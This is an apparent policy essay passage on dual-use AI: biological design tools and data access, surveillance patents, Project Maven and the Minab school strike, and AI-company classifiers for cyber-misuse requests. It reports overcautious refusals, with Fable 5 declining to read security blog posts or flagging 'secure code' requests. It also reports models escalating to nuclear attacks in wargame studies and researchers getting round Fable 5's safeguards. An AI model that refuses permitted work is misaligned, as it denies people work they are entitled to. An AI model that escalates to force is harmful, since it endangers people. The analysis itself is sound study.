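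*Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee and colleagues, RAND, December 2026) takes the idea further by linking several specific capabilities of biological tools to policy responses. It includes steps officials can take to prepare before a tool reaches a threshold. Lee and colleagues argue that governments cannot respond to a new hazard in anything close to real time because no mechanism ties safeguards to particular advances. For example, existing conditions on funding for hazardous biology apply to certain pathogens and experiments and contain little about models.

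RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes a 2025 workshop in Paris, held alongside an international AI summit, where about 25 experts from government, industry and research strongly favoured thresholds of this kind. The workshop was small, and the organisations that convened it were already interested in the subject.

If-then rules have an advantage over a ban on single-purpose research, because nobody has to show that a capability has no good uses. Officials can also match the response to the benefits at stake. They might only monitor a tool that crosses a low threshold, which would burden its legitimate users very little, and could limit access to one that crosses a higher threshold. Officials still have to weigh misuse against legitimate use when they choose a response, but people can argue about that choice before there is an emergency.

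The weak point is measurement, because somebody has to notice that a tool has crossed the line. Reading about tools instead of testing them is harder to justify once a rating has legal consequences. Raters can work with a vague boundary between Amber and Red, but a developer facing restrictions would want to know what the tool had done, on what test, and how close it had come to passing.

### Restricting data instead of tools

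If the right data are the bottleneck, a government could restrict only the most hazardous biological data, such as measurements of how changes to a dangerous pathogen affect its behaviour, and leave the tools and most other data open. Maiwald and colleagues' experiments with filtered protein models suggest that withholding viral data mainly damages predictions about viruses. The hazardous datasets are also slow and expensive to produce, and a funder can know about one before any model trains on it. Restrictions on tools often come too late because, as Zakaria points out, developers cannot recall a tool after an open release.

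The reply is that vaccine research and surveillance of new variants need the same data. Chan and colleagues mention laboratory experiments that measured how mutations in the coronavirus's spike protein affected its ability to escape immunity. A health agency that finds a new variant needs such measurements to judge whether existing vaccines will still work. So far, dividing biological data into narrower categories has not isolated one that only an attacker would want.

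The usual compromise is tiered access, in which the public gets the ordinary data and people who can show a good reason get the rest. Tessa and Anemone (2025) report in the biosecurity newsletter *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* that a leading journal formally endorsed this arrangement for hazardous data behind a paper on biosecurity screening. One of the organisations involved calls it the first such endorsement by a leading journal. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has proposed something similar for the tools themselves, with tiers of access matched to levels of risk and ways to check that a user is legitimate.

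How much benefit this preserves depends on who the legitimate users are. A few dozen established vaccine laboratories could probably put up with an application form. Disease surveillance is harder to accommodate because it depends on many laboratories in many countries sharing results quickly, and those that first encounter a new disease may be the least able to prove their credentials to a committee abroad. During an outbreak, a two-week delay could do more harm than the restriction was likely to prevent. A workable scheme would need to approve known public-health laboratories in advance and have funding for the checks.

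### General-purpose models enter the field

Rules have usually treated AI and biological tools as separate things. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that rules designed for chatbots may miss dangerous biological tools. For example, a rule might apply only above a certain amount of computing power, but it is unclear how well computing power tracks the risk from a specialised biological model. Such models also come from many scattered research groups, rather than the handful of companies that make the leading chatbots. The obvious remedy is a separate set of rules for specialist tools.

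That remedy has looked weaker since 24 November 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that its general-purpose models could design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), describes two experiments. In the first, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets, and specialist models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) showed binding, with at least one success for every target. In the second, the model rewrote parts of existing antibodies. Binding was found for 128 of 182 redesigned sequences for nanobodies, a small type of antibody, and for 179 of 272 fragments based on antibodies used as medicines.

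RFdiffusion, a leading specialist tool, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper. The two figures suggest that the specialist was still ahead in the laboratory, though the comparison is rough because they come from separate experiments. On a computer test of designing proteins around a required structural feature, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The general model still needed specialist help in the first experiment, so it is a partial substitute for such tools at present.

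Language models can also work with the specialist tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, considers AI agents that can select and operate these tools. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, excelled at running protein-design workflows and reproducing published biological AI tools. Restricting the distribution of a particular tool is less effective if a general model can rebuild it from the published description.

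So a list of restricted specialist tools would become increasingly incomplete. Zakaria had already warned that the boundaries between design tools, biological foundation models and general AI were blurring, and that fixed categories would miss the risks between them. A threshold based on what a system can do would cover both GPT-6 and RFdiffusion. But most people use GPT-6 for writing, programming or other tasks unrelated to proteins, so restricting the whole model to control this one ability would sacrifice far more than restricting RFdiffusion would. OpenAI can limit biological requests on its own servers and leave the rest of the model available. With an equally capable open-weight model, a regulator would have to either restrict the whole model or accept its biological abilities.

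## Targeting: patent records and military case histories

Targeting looks like the best candidate for single-purpose research. Doctors and drug companies would lose something if a government restricted biological design tools, but it is harder to think of a civilian who would miss software for choosing what to attack. Patents can help test that impression because they record what people try to build from research on image recognition. So can the history of Project Maven, the core of the American military's targeting software, which the United States used on a large scale in its 2026 war with Iran.

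### From research papers to patents

Targeting software relies on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature* in 2025) linked more than 19,000 papers presented at the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020 to more than 23,000 patents that cite them.

Six researchers then read 100 papers and 100 citing patents line by line and noted what each extracted data about. When a document fitted several categories, they chose the one closest to the human body.

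| Subject of the data | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, most often faces | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies | 36% | 38% |
| Places people use, such as homes, offices and streets | 18% | 16% |
| Other traces of people, such as their preferences | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified "objects" or "images" | 9% | 13% |
| Only things unrelated to people | 1% | 1% |

The first four rows account for 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents. The readers also looked for inventions that would leave all the data under the control of the person it described, and found none. But the categories are broad. For example, one paper under "places" is about dividing a scene into objects, and its example picture happens to show an office.

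To cover the whole collection, Kalluri and colleagues searched the patents for a list of words and counted any that contained at least one of them as a surveillance patent. Among papers cited in any patent, the share cited in a surveillance patent rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. The number of papers cited in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold, from about 330 to about 1,840. Much of that increase reflects general growth in patenting, since the number of papers cited in any patent rose 3.5-fold.

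A citation shows that the applicant or a patent examiner thought the paper relevant to the invention, but not that the invention depended on the paper or that anyone built the invention. An inventor may cite a paper only to explain how the new method differs. Patents also tend to list many possible uses, because a broad description can support a broad legal claim. A manual check found that over 99% of the matched citations were genuine, though the matching missed about a fifth of all citations.

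The word list is less reliable. It includes "surveillance", "prison" and "license plate", but also "pedestrian", "street", "office" and "hand". A patent for a car that brakes when someone steps into the road would count, and so might one for a scanner that helps a surgeon examine an injured hand. Kalluri and colleagues inspected ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable ones, such as "store", which usually referred to computer memory. But they were checking whether a word indicated data about people or the places they use, a much wider category than spying.

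The rule for counting papers raises the figures further, because a paper qualifies if any patent citing it contains a listed word. About half of the patents contain one. If those patents were spread at random, a paper cited by three patents would have a seven in eight chance of qualifying.

A word search can also miss documents about people, because authors often refer to people as "objects", as Kalluri and colleagues found. One paper on classifying objects never mentions people in its text, but tiny labels in its first figure include "person sitting". Such omissions are one reason Kalluri and colleagues regard their counts as a lower bound.

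### People-detection has ordinary uses

Detecting people also serves road safety and medicine. Nature Asia's *コンピューターサイエンス:コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025), the press release for the published study, itself mentions driverless cars and robotics among the uses of computer vision. *Vision-Based People Counting and Tracking for Urban Environments* says such systems can help sociologists and urban researchers, but warns that the same recordings can expose people's private lives.

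Kalluri and colleagues reply that, according to surveillance studies, the mere possibility of being watched can make people afraid and lead them to censor themselves. A camera that counts shoppers for a town planner may therefore do some harm even if nobody misuses the recordings. That harm should be counted, but it does not cancel the benefit of a car that stops in time.

Their results make a ban on harmful-only research look less promising. In 74% of the institutions they examined, and 83% of the countries, most of the papers cited in patents had links to surveillance patents. Papers on topics with no obvious connection to people, such as computer graphics, also had these links. Abeba Birhane, one of the researchers, told Trinity College Dublin that people generally assume only a small portion of the field is harmful, but that the team had found "pervasive and normalised surveillance".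 If Birhane is right, a regulator could not single out a small harmful part of the field to ban. Kalluri and colleagues accept this, and call for researchers to challenge the foundations of the discipline.

None of these figures measures how much of the research contributes to weapons. The word list contains "army", "combat" and "enemy", but the totals combine them with words such as "advertisement" and "pedestrian". A count restricted to military patents would help, although it would probably miss a great deal. CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, counted published surveillance research in *Surveillance in the CV Literature*, which points out that such counts leave out classified research and unpublished work inside companies. Those two groups must include much of the research on targeting. Military funding is no better a guide to purpose, since the US Office of Naval Research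 helped pay for YOLOv3, an ordinary object detector.

### What Project Maven is made of

Military interest in computer vision is older than any of these patents. Kalluri and colleagues trace the field's origins to attempts to identify targets and gather intelligence in war. Automatic target recognition is the military term for software that finds and classifies possible targets in images or other sensor data. Modern versions can use ordinary object detection with military categories, as Shuvo and colleagues did with drone images.

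The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to apply computer vision to drone footage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) says the project was meant to sort through video of Middle Eastern battlegrounds and pick out places where militants might be hiding. According to Defense One (2026), Google designed the system to help analysts who had far more video than they could watch, then withdrew in 2018 after employees objected to helping the Pentagon. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over.

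Under Palantir, the project became the Maven Smart System and took on much more of the targeting work. It now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into a single picture of the battlefield. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that it also identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and proposes munitions and a direction of attack. Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems.

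In late 2024, the developers added Claude, Anthropic's language model. Klare reports that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, it can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

| Stage | General part | Part specific to targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Drone video, from 2017 | Image recognition | Searching for militants' hideouts |
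| Data fusion, under Palantir | Combining images, signals and reports on one screen | Pairing each target with a unit and a weapon |
| Language model, from late 2024 | Searching and summarising documents | Producing and ranking lists of targets |

The parts of targeting systems that took the most AI research are general-purpose. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Maven runs on Gotham, a Palantir platform that police forces and private companies also use, and that Claude is used to scan and summarise relevant documents. Law firms want language models for much the same work. A ban on research into image recognition, data fusion or document summaries would affect far more than the armed forces.

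A regulator could try to restrict only the specific parts, as a US export control does with one narrow kind of imagery-analysis software. Weapon pairing looks like the best target for such a rule, since the only reason to match a missile to a building is to attack it, but the underlying problem is matching scarce resources to demands. Albergotti compares it to ordering a takeaway, and an ambulance service solves a similar problem when it decides which crew to send. Pairing can also reduce harm, because a commander attacking a lawful target beside a block of flats may be able to choose a smaller bomb.

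Target lists also help protect sites that should not be attacked. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list that officials have built up over decades and military lawyers scrutinise. Former officials told Albergotti that a site recognised as a school would come off it. Rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may attack, are as specific to warfare as anything in the system, and they exist partly to prevent wrongful attacks. Research on target lists therefore includes research on finding mistakes in them.

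### The strike on the school in Minab

The war began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. The White House later counted more than 13,000 American strikes in the first 38 days. The targets included over 2,000 command-and-control sites and 1,500 air-defence sites. The White House called all the targets legitimate, while news organisations reported that civilian buildings had been destroyed.

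The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab was among the places hit on the first morning. The site had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, while Iranian state media reported 168.

In its published findings, the UN mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime (*UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report in Gulf News, September). It concluded that the missiles hit the building the attackers had aimed at and did not stray from the neighbouring base. That does not mean the attackers knew it was a school. The mission faulted them for failing to check, which it called "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The finding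 is not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it.

The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October. It assigned the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has kept it since, Egypt Independent reports. In July, lawmakers publicly demanded the findings, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

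This account of the cause therefore relies on journalists and their mostly unnamed sources. These sources largely agree that the military's information about the site was out of date, but they disagree about how much AI contributed.

Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that the mistake was due to human error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target list, and said AI would have been less likely to make such an error. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. The sources said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site that would have been on the list long before the war.

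Later reports gave Maven a larger role. According to EconoTimes's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, people involved in the internal review said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven recommended attacking it on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.

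These accounts can be reconciled. People could have put the compound on the list years earlier and failed to update the record, and Maven could then have recommended it based on that record. If so, the software repeated an old human mistake and made it easier to act on. Two other reports fit this explanation. The Decoder relays a Los Angeles Times story that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years before, but others missed the note and the military's systems did not share information. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's account, from three sources, that officers ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, even though the targeting platform displayed alerts.

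Claude's part is uncertain. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The difference may be small in practice if busy officers treat most points of interest as targets. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing the school. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to an Outlook India article from September.

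### Speed, and what it is worth

None of these accounts describes software that is useful only for wrongful attacks. The same system that recommended the school also recommended radar stations. With an up-to-date record, it would presumably have left the school out. A computer-vision program that compares old and new satellite images might also have flagged the new walls, but Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for that comparison.

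Someone who thinks the United States had no right to attack Iran will regard every strike in the war as wrong, but a country under attack could use such a system to find the invader's missile batteries.

Supporters of the work stress speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". American officials say that fast retargeting stopped Iran from rebuilding its forces between attacks. Supporters could also argue that an outnumbered defender needs speed more than an aggressor does.

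Critics worry about the same speed. Maven reportedly cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, which leaves less time to notice errors in a record. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British policy institute, warns that approval could become a formality if people accept the machine's recommendations without question, a tendency known as automation bias. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* likewise argues that analysts must know when to question the software. A system that makes fewer mistakes per strike than people do could still kill more civilians in total if it enables many more strikes.

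The military benefit of faster targeting may also be smaller than it looks. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Under Anderljung and Hazell's misuse-use trade-off, a smaller benefit from speed makes it easier to justify rules that slow targeting. But the harm from delay would vary from war to war, and the same delay might do great harm to a country trying to stop incoming missiles.

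### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic tried to limit its military work according to how its model would be used. Klare reports that the United States barred the company from serving its armed forces because it refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Anthropic had not objected to every military use, since Claude had been part of Maven for more than a year when the war began. Its limits would have allowed an officer to ask Claude to summarize intelligence about a missile battery, but would not have allowed the military to build Claude into a weapon that chose and attacked targets by itself.

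This kind of restriction has a clear advantage over a ban on research because it leaves the model's abilities unchanged. Hospitals and programmers lose nothing, and the military can keep the uses that the supplier accepts. It also distinguishes between uses that need many of the same skills, such as reading drone reports for a human analyst and reading them for an autonomous weapon.

Relying on a supplier's terms of use has two weaknesses, and the Iran war exposed both. The first is that the supplier has to know what its customer is doing. If Amodei could not find out whether Claude had contributed to the most heavily reported strike of the war, Anthropic would have had trouble detecting a less publicized breach of its terms. Military secrecy presumably makes misuse harder to detect than it is with ordinary customers.

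The customer can also switch suppliers. Klare says the Pentagon recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to take over Anthropic's role. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the administration told a federal court it had used Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, to help carry out strikes on Iran. The administration was defending one of Musk's data centres in a lawsuit at the time, so it had a reason to emphasise Grok's importance. Still, general-purpose models are similar enough that when one company refuses, the main effect may be that another does the work. A law could set the same limits for every supplier.

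Governments and companies also disagree about who should decide. A government can argue that elected officials are answerable for military operations and that a software company is not. A company can reply that nobody is obliged to sell a product for a purpose they think is wrong. Both arguments are reasonable, and neither depends on whether the technology has other uses.

### Banning a function instead of a system

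Many people who want limits on military AI would ban certain weapon functions but leave most of the research behind them alone. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) endorse arms control for military AI and describe an earlier proposal by Simmons-Edler and colleagues. That proposal would ban the use of autonomous weapons that act independently of humans, establish an agreed scale of autonomy, and make governments more open about the systems they plan and deploy.

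Fujimoto and Benz also describe experiments in which language models played the leaders of rival countries. In one study, all five models showed some tendency to escalate, and in rare cases they launched nuclear attacks. Results like these are a reason to keep a model from deciding whether to use force, but not to stop it from translating a captured document. A ban on using models for decisions about force therefore fits the evidence better than a ban on the models themselves.

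Even attacking without human approval is not a single-purpose function, because it has some lawful uses. A ship's crew may have only seconds to react to an incoming missile, and an automatic defence that needs human approval may fire too late. Supporters of a ban would have to weigh harms against benefits, either by making an exception for such cases or by arguing that the risk of autonomous attacks outweighs the loss of these defences.

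Outsiders would also struggle to verify the ban. Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI with the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked identical from the outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable test exists for AI, and a drone's owner, like the owner of Hickey's missile launcher, could change the software after the inspectors left. Fujimoto and Benz therefore want AI researchers to work on verification, and they suggest that governments could begin with voluntary openness about their military AI.

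*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw the Minab strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. By every account so far, Maven advised people and did not launch the missiles. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a human made the final decision, though this is his own assessment and not a finding of the inquiry. A ban on weapons that act without humans would not have covered the strike.

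A procedural rule might have helped. The military could require someone to compare recent satellite images with older ones before it attacks any site whose record is more than a few months old. This would take some time in a fast campaign, and it would work only if officers followed the rule when they were in a hurry. It would not restrict any research, and computer vision already does this kind of comparison well.

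## Cyber-offence: how deployed models sort requests

Companies that sell AI models already sort cybersecurity requests automatically by how likely each one is to lead to harm. They have to draw fine distinctions because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Both look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone make software do what its owner never intended. Both also write exploits, which are programs or inputs that take advantage of those flaws. Attackers use exploits to break in, and defenders use them to prove that a flaw is real.

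Anthropic published an early version of its sorting scheme in April 2026, in the system card (a report on testing and safety) for Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic did not release it to the public, and instead gave access to selected companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software.

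### From three classes to four

To watch for misuse, Anthropic used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They looked for three classes of request.

| Class | Anthropic's description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Benign uses should be very rare | Developing computer worms |
| High-risk dual use | Some benign uses, but attacks could do significant harm | Developing exploits |
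| Dual use | Frequent benign uses, with some potential for harm | Detecting vulnerabilities |

Anthropic did not block any of these for the Glasswing partners, whom it trusted to work on defence. For strong models on general release, it planned to block prohibited uses and, in most cases, high-risk dual uses.

Anthropic claimed that benign uses of the activities in the prohibited class would be rare, not that the activities were single-purpose. Its own example, the worm, shows why the weaker claim is safer. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. In 1982 John Shoch and Jon Hupp, of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, described worms they had written to share computing work among idle office machines. If one machine dropped out, the worm searched for another. The purpose was innocent, although one worm malfunctioned overnight and crashed computers around the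 building.

The Xerox machines accepted programs over the network, so the worms did not break into anything. Engineers today can share work among computers with scheduling software that doesn't spread by itself. Benign requests for worms are therefore probably very rare, even though worms have had a good use. The Xerox worms were legitimate because the machines' owner permitted them, and nobody can tell that from a program's code. Laws against hacking tools face the same difficulty.

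In June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of similar ability, with classifiers meant to stop dangerous security requests. In July it published a longer list with four classes, which split the old dual-use class into low-risk dual use, such as scanning systems that anyone can reach over the internet, and benign use, such as installing security updates. Anthropic also conceded that "all security capabilities are dual use".

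The meaning of "prohibited" had changed too. An activity could now be prohibited because it offers defenders little, because it is plainly criminal, or because it contributes to very great harm. Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading detection to test their own alarms. These would not have qualified under the April wording, which excluded activities with regular benign uses. By July, Anthropic was weighing harm against benefit, much as Anderljung and Hazell recommend, and classing the worst cases as prohibited.

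Ransomware, which locks up a victim's files until the victim pays, is probably the most one-sided item on the list, but Anthropic has a legitimate use for it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Fable 5.1, describes tests, run in isolated environments, in which an automated attacker tries to get protected models to carry out tasks that include ransomware. Anthropic needs these tests to find out whether its safeguards work. But few people have a reason like that, and most of them can work under supervision, so restricting everyone else does little harm.

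High-risk dual use is much harder to handle because it covers activities that security professionals carry out in their daily work. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems and report what they find. Anthropic distinguishes the tester from the criminal by asking "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?", neither of which a classifier can determine from the request alone.

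The July list also sorts some requests by what rival models can do. Looking for a vulnerability counts as high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find it, and low-risk if they could. The same request can therefore become low-risk when rival models improve, even though the user's purpose has not changed. This is a sensible way to estimate how much harm a restriction would prevent, but it does not show what the activity is for.

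### Exploiting flaws and finding them

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on exercises in which the solver has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

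No one defended the simulated network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network.

Such exercises mix several skills. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and treated finding flaws and exploiting them separately. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, which is good evidence of a jump in exploitation skill.

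The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. No public benchmark was difficult enough to separate the leading models, so Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities on record from 21 organisations. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in model credits to Project Glasswing, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme added to the spending. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was much better than the AI tools the project had already used.

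Anthropic's later tests, reported in its September system card, compare the two skills more directly. In one test, models looked for flaws in 228 open-source projects from roughly 830 starting points, and scored higher the more control they could gain through a flaw. In another, they had 250 attempts to turn known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser into working exploits.

| Model | Found a flaw | Targets with the top score for control | Firefox attempts that gave a full exploit |
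|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 88.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 98.0% |

The three models were almost equally good at finding flaws but differed widely in how well they exploited them. They may have been so close at finding flaws partly because all three had found most of the flaws present. Still, the two skills are distinct enough that a model can be much better at one than the other.

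For a while, there was a model with the balance a regulator would like. In March 2026 Anthropic's researchers wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. It produced two exploits in several hundred attempts at the Firefox flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview produced 181. Nobody has shown how to give a model Mythos Preview's skill at finding and fixing flaws while keeping its skill at exploiting them at Opus 4.6's level.

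Defenders would also lose a check on false alarms if a developer could do this. The internet company Cloudflare thought that Mythos Preview raised few false alarms, and so did the maintainers of curl, despite those four. Epoch AI attributes this partly to the model's skill at exploitation, because a working exploit confirms that a suspected flaw is real. Without that check, software maintainers would have to investigate many more reports by hand.

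### Where the skill came from

If a company has to train a model specifically to attack software, a regulator could restrict that training, but there may be no such training to restrict if the model gains the skill by getting better at programming in general.

Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that the company did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its cyber-offence abilities, which followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The same improvements made it better at repairing flaws. On this account, a ban on training models for cyber-offence would not have prevented Mythos Preview.

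Some outsiders, who have no inside knowledge, suspect that the developer trained the model specifically for security, because it improved much more there than at most other things. Attacking software also suits reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. There is plenty of open-source software to practise on, and a program can check whether an attack worked. If the outsiders are right, other developers could produce similar skill fairly soon, perhaps with smaller models.

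Uneven improvement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a long task can magnify a general gain in reliability. In an invented example, finding a flaw takes 3 steps, exploiting it takes 20, and a model must get every step right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will find the flaw in 0.8³, or 51%, of attempts and exploit it in 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If its reliability rises to 95% per step, those figures become 86% and 36%. Its success at exploitation has risen about thirtyfold and its success at finding flaws has less than doubled, even though it improved equally at every step.

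Either general gains or targeted training could therefore have produced the jump that Epoch measured. Anthropic is much better placed than its critics to know what it trained the model on, but the word "explicitly" does not rule out training on ordinary coding exercises that happened to include security flaws.

Even if the sceptics are right, the training would not be single-purpose, because a company that wanted a model to confirm suspected flaws for defenders would train it on much the same exercises. Banning those exercises might have delayed Mythos Preview, but it would also have delayed the defenders' model. General progress might have produced the skill later anyway.

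### Safeguards on Fable 5 and its successors

Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At the launch on 9 June, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

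That figure includes requests that the classifiers were right to stop, so it isn't an error rate. It also averages over the many users who never mention security. Security specialists seem to have been affected much more. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, complained that Fable 5 refused even to read a blog post if it touched on security. Matt Suiche, a veteran of the field, said that asking for "secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards, SC Media reports.

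Many of these mistakes are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws Fable 5 had found for Amazon, and every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report.

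To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier. In over 99% of cases it stops the technique that Amazon reported, but it also flags more harmless coding and debugging. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, its customers lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, and then had some of their ordinary work flagged, because of output that an attacker could have got from another model.

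Fable 5.1, released in September, has a narrower rule. Anthropic lets it look for vulnerabilities in source code, the readable text that programmers write, but not in binaries, the compiled files that computers run. The reason is that software's owners usually have the source code, while attackers often have only the binary. Having the source code is a good proxy for defensive use, but the rule also stops a hospital with only the binary from using the model to check the software in a scanner it has bought. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 had, but still more than Opus 5 did.

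Unlike the filtering experiments, none of this removes the skill from the model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. That lets Anthropic change the boundary within weeks, as it did in June, and lift it for chosen customers. It also means the boundary would disappear if the weights leaked.

### Measuring both kinds of mistake

A company can avoid helping attackers by refusing everything, so a fair test has to count the good requests that a model refuses as well as the bad ones that it answers. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, built such a test from 430 pieces of vulnerable software. For each one, they asked a model for three things separately:

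- an analysis, which finds and explains a flaw;
- a proof of concept, which shows with a minimal example that the flaw is real;
- an exploit, which uses the flaw to achieve something unauthorised.

They counted every analysis as safe and every exploit as risky. Proofs of concept can be either, so three security experts graded each one from 1 to 4 by how close it would bring someone to a working attack. In the main results, the 157 proofs of concept in grades 1 and 2 count as safe and the 273 in grades 3 and 4 count as risky, for a total of 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

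Pairs of experts gave the same grade only 52.5% of the time, and in about one case in six they disagreed about whether a request was safe or risky. A classifier trained on such labels cannot be much more precise than the people who assigned them.

Saebo and colleagues scored each model as follows:

refusal quality = share of safe requests answered + share of risky requests refused − 1.

A model that answers everything or refuses everything scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. A crude rule that answers every analysis request and refuses the rest would answer 430 of the 587 safe requests (73.3%) and refuse all the risky ones, for a score of 0.733. None of the ten models did better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came closest, at 0.724, by following almost exactly that rule.

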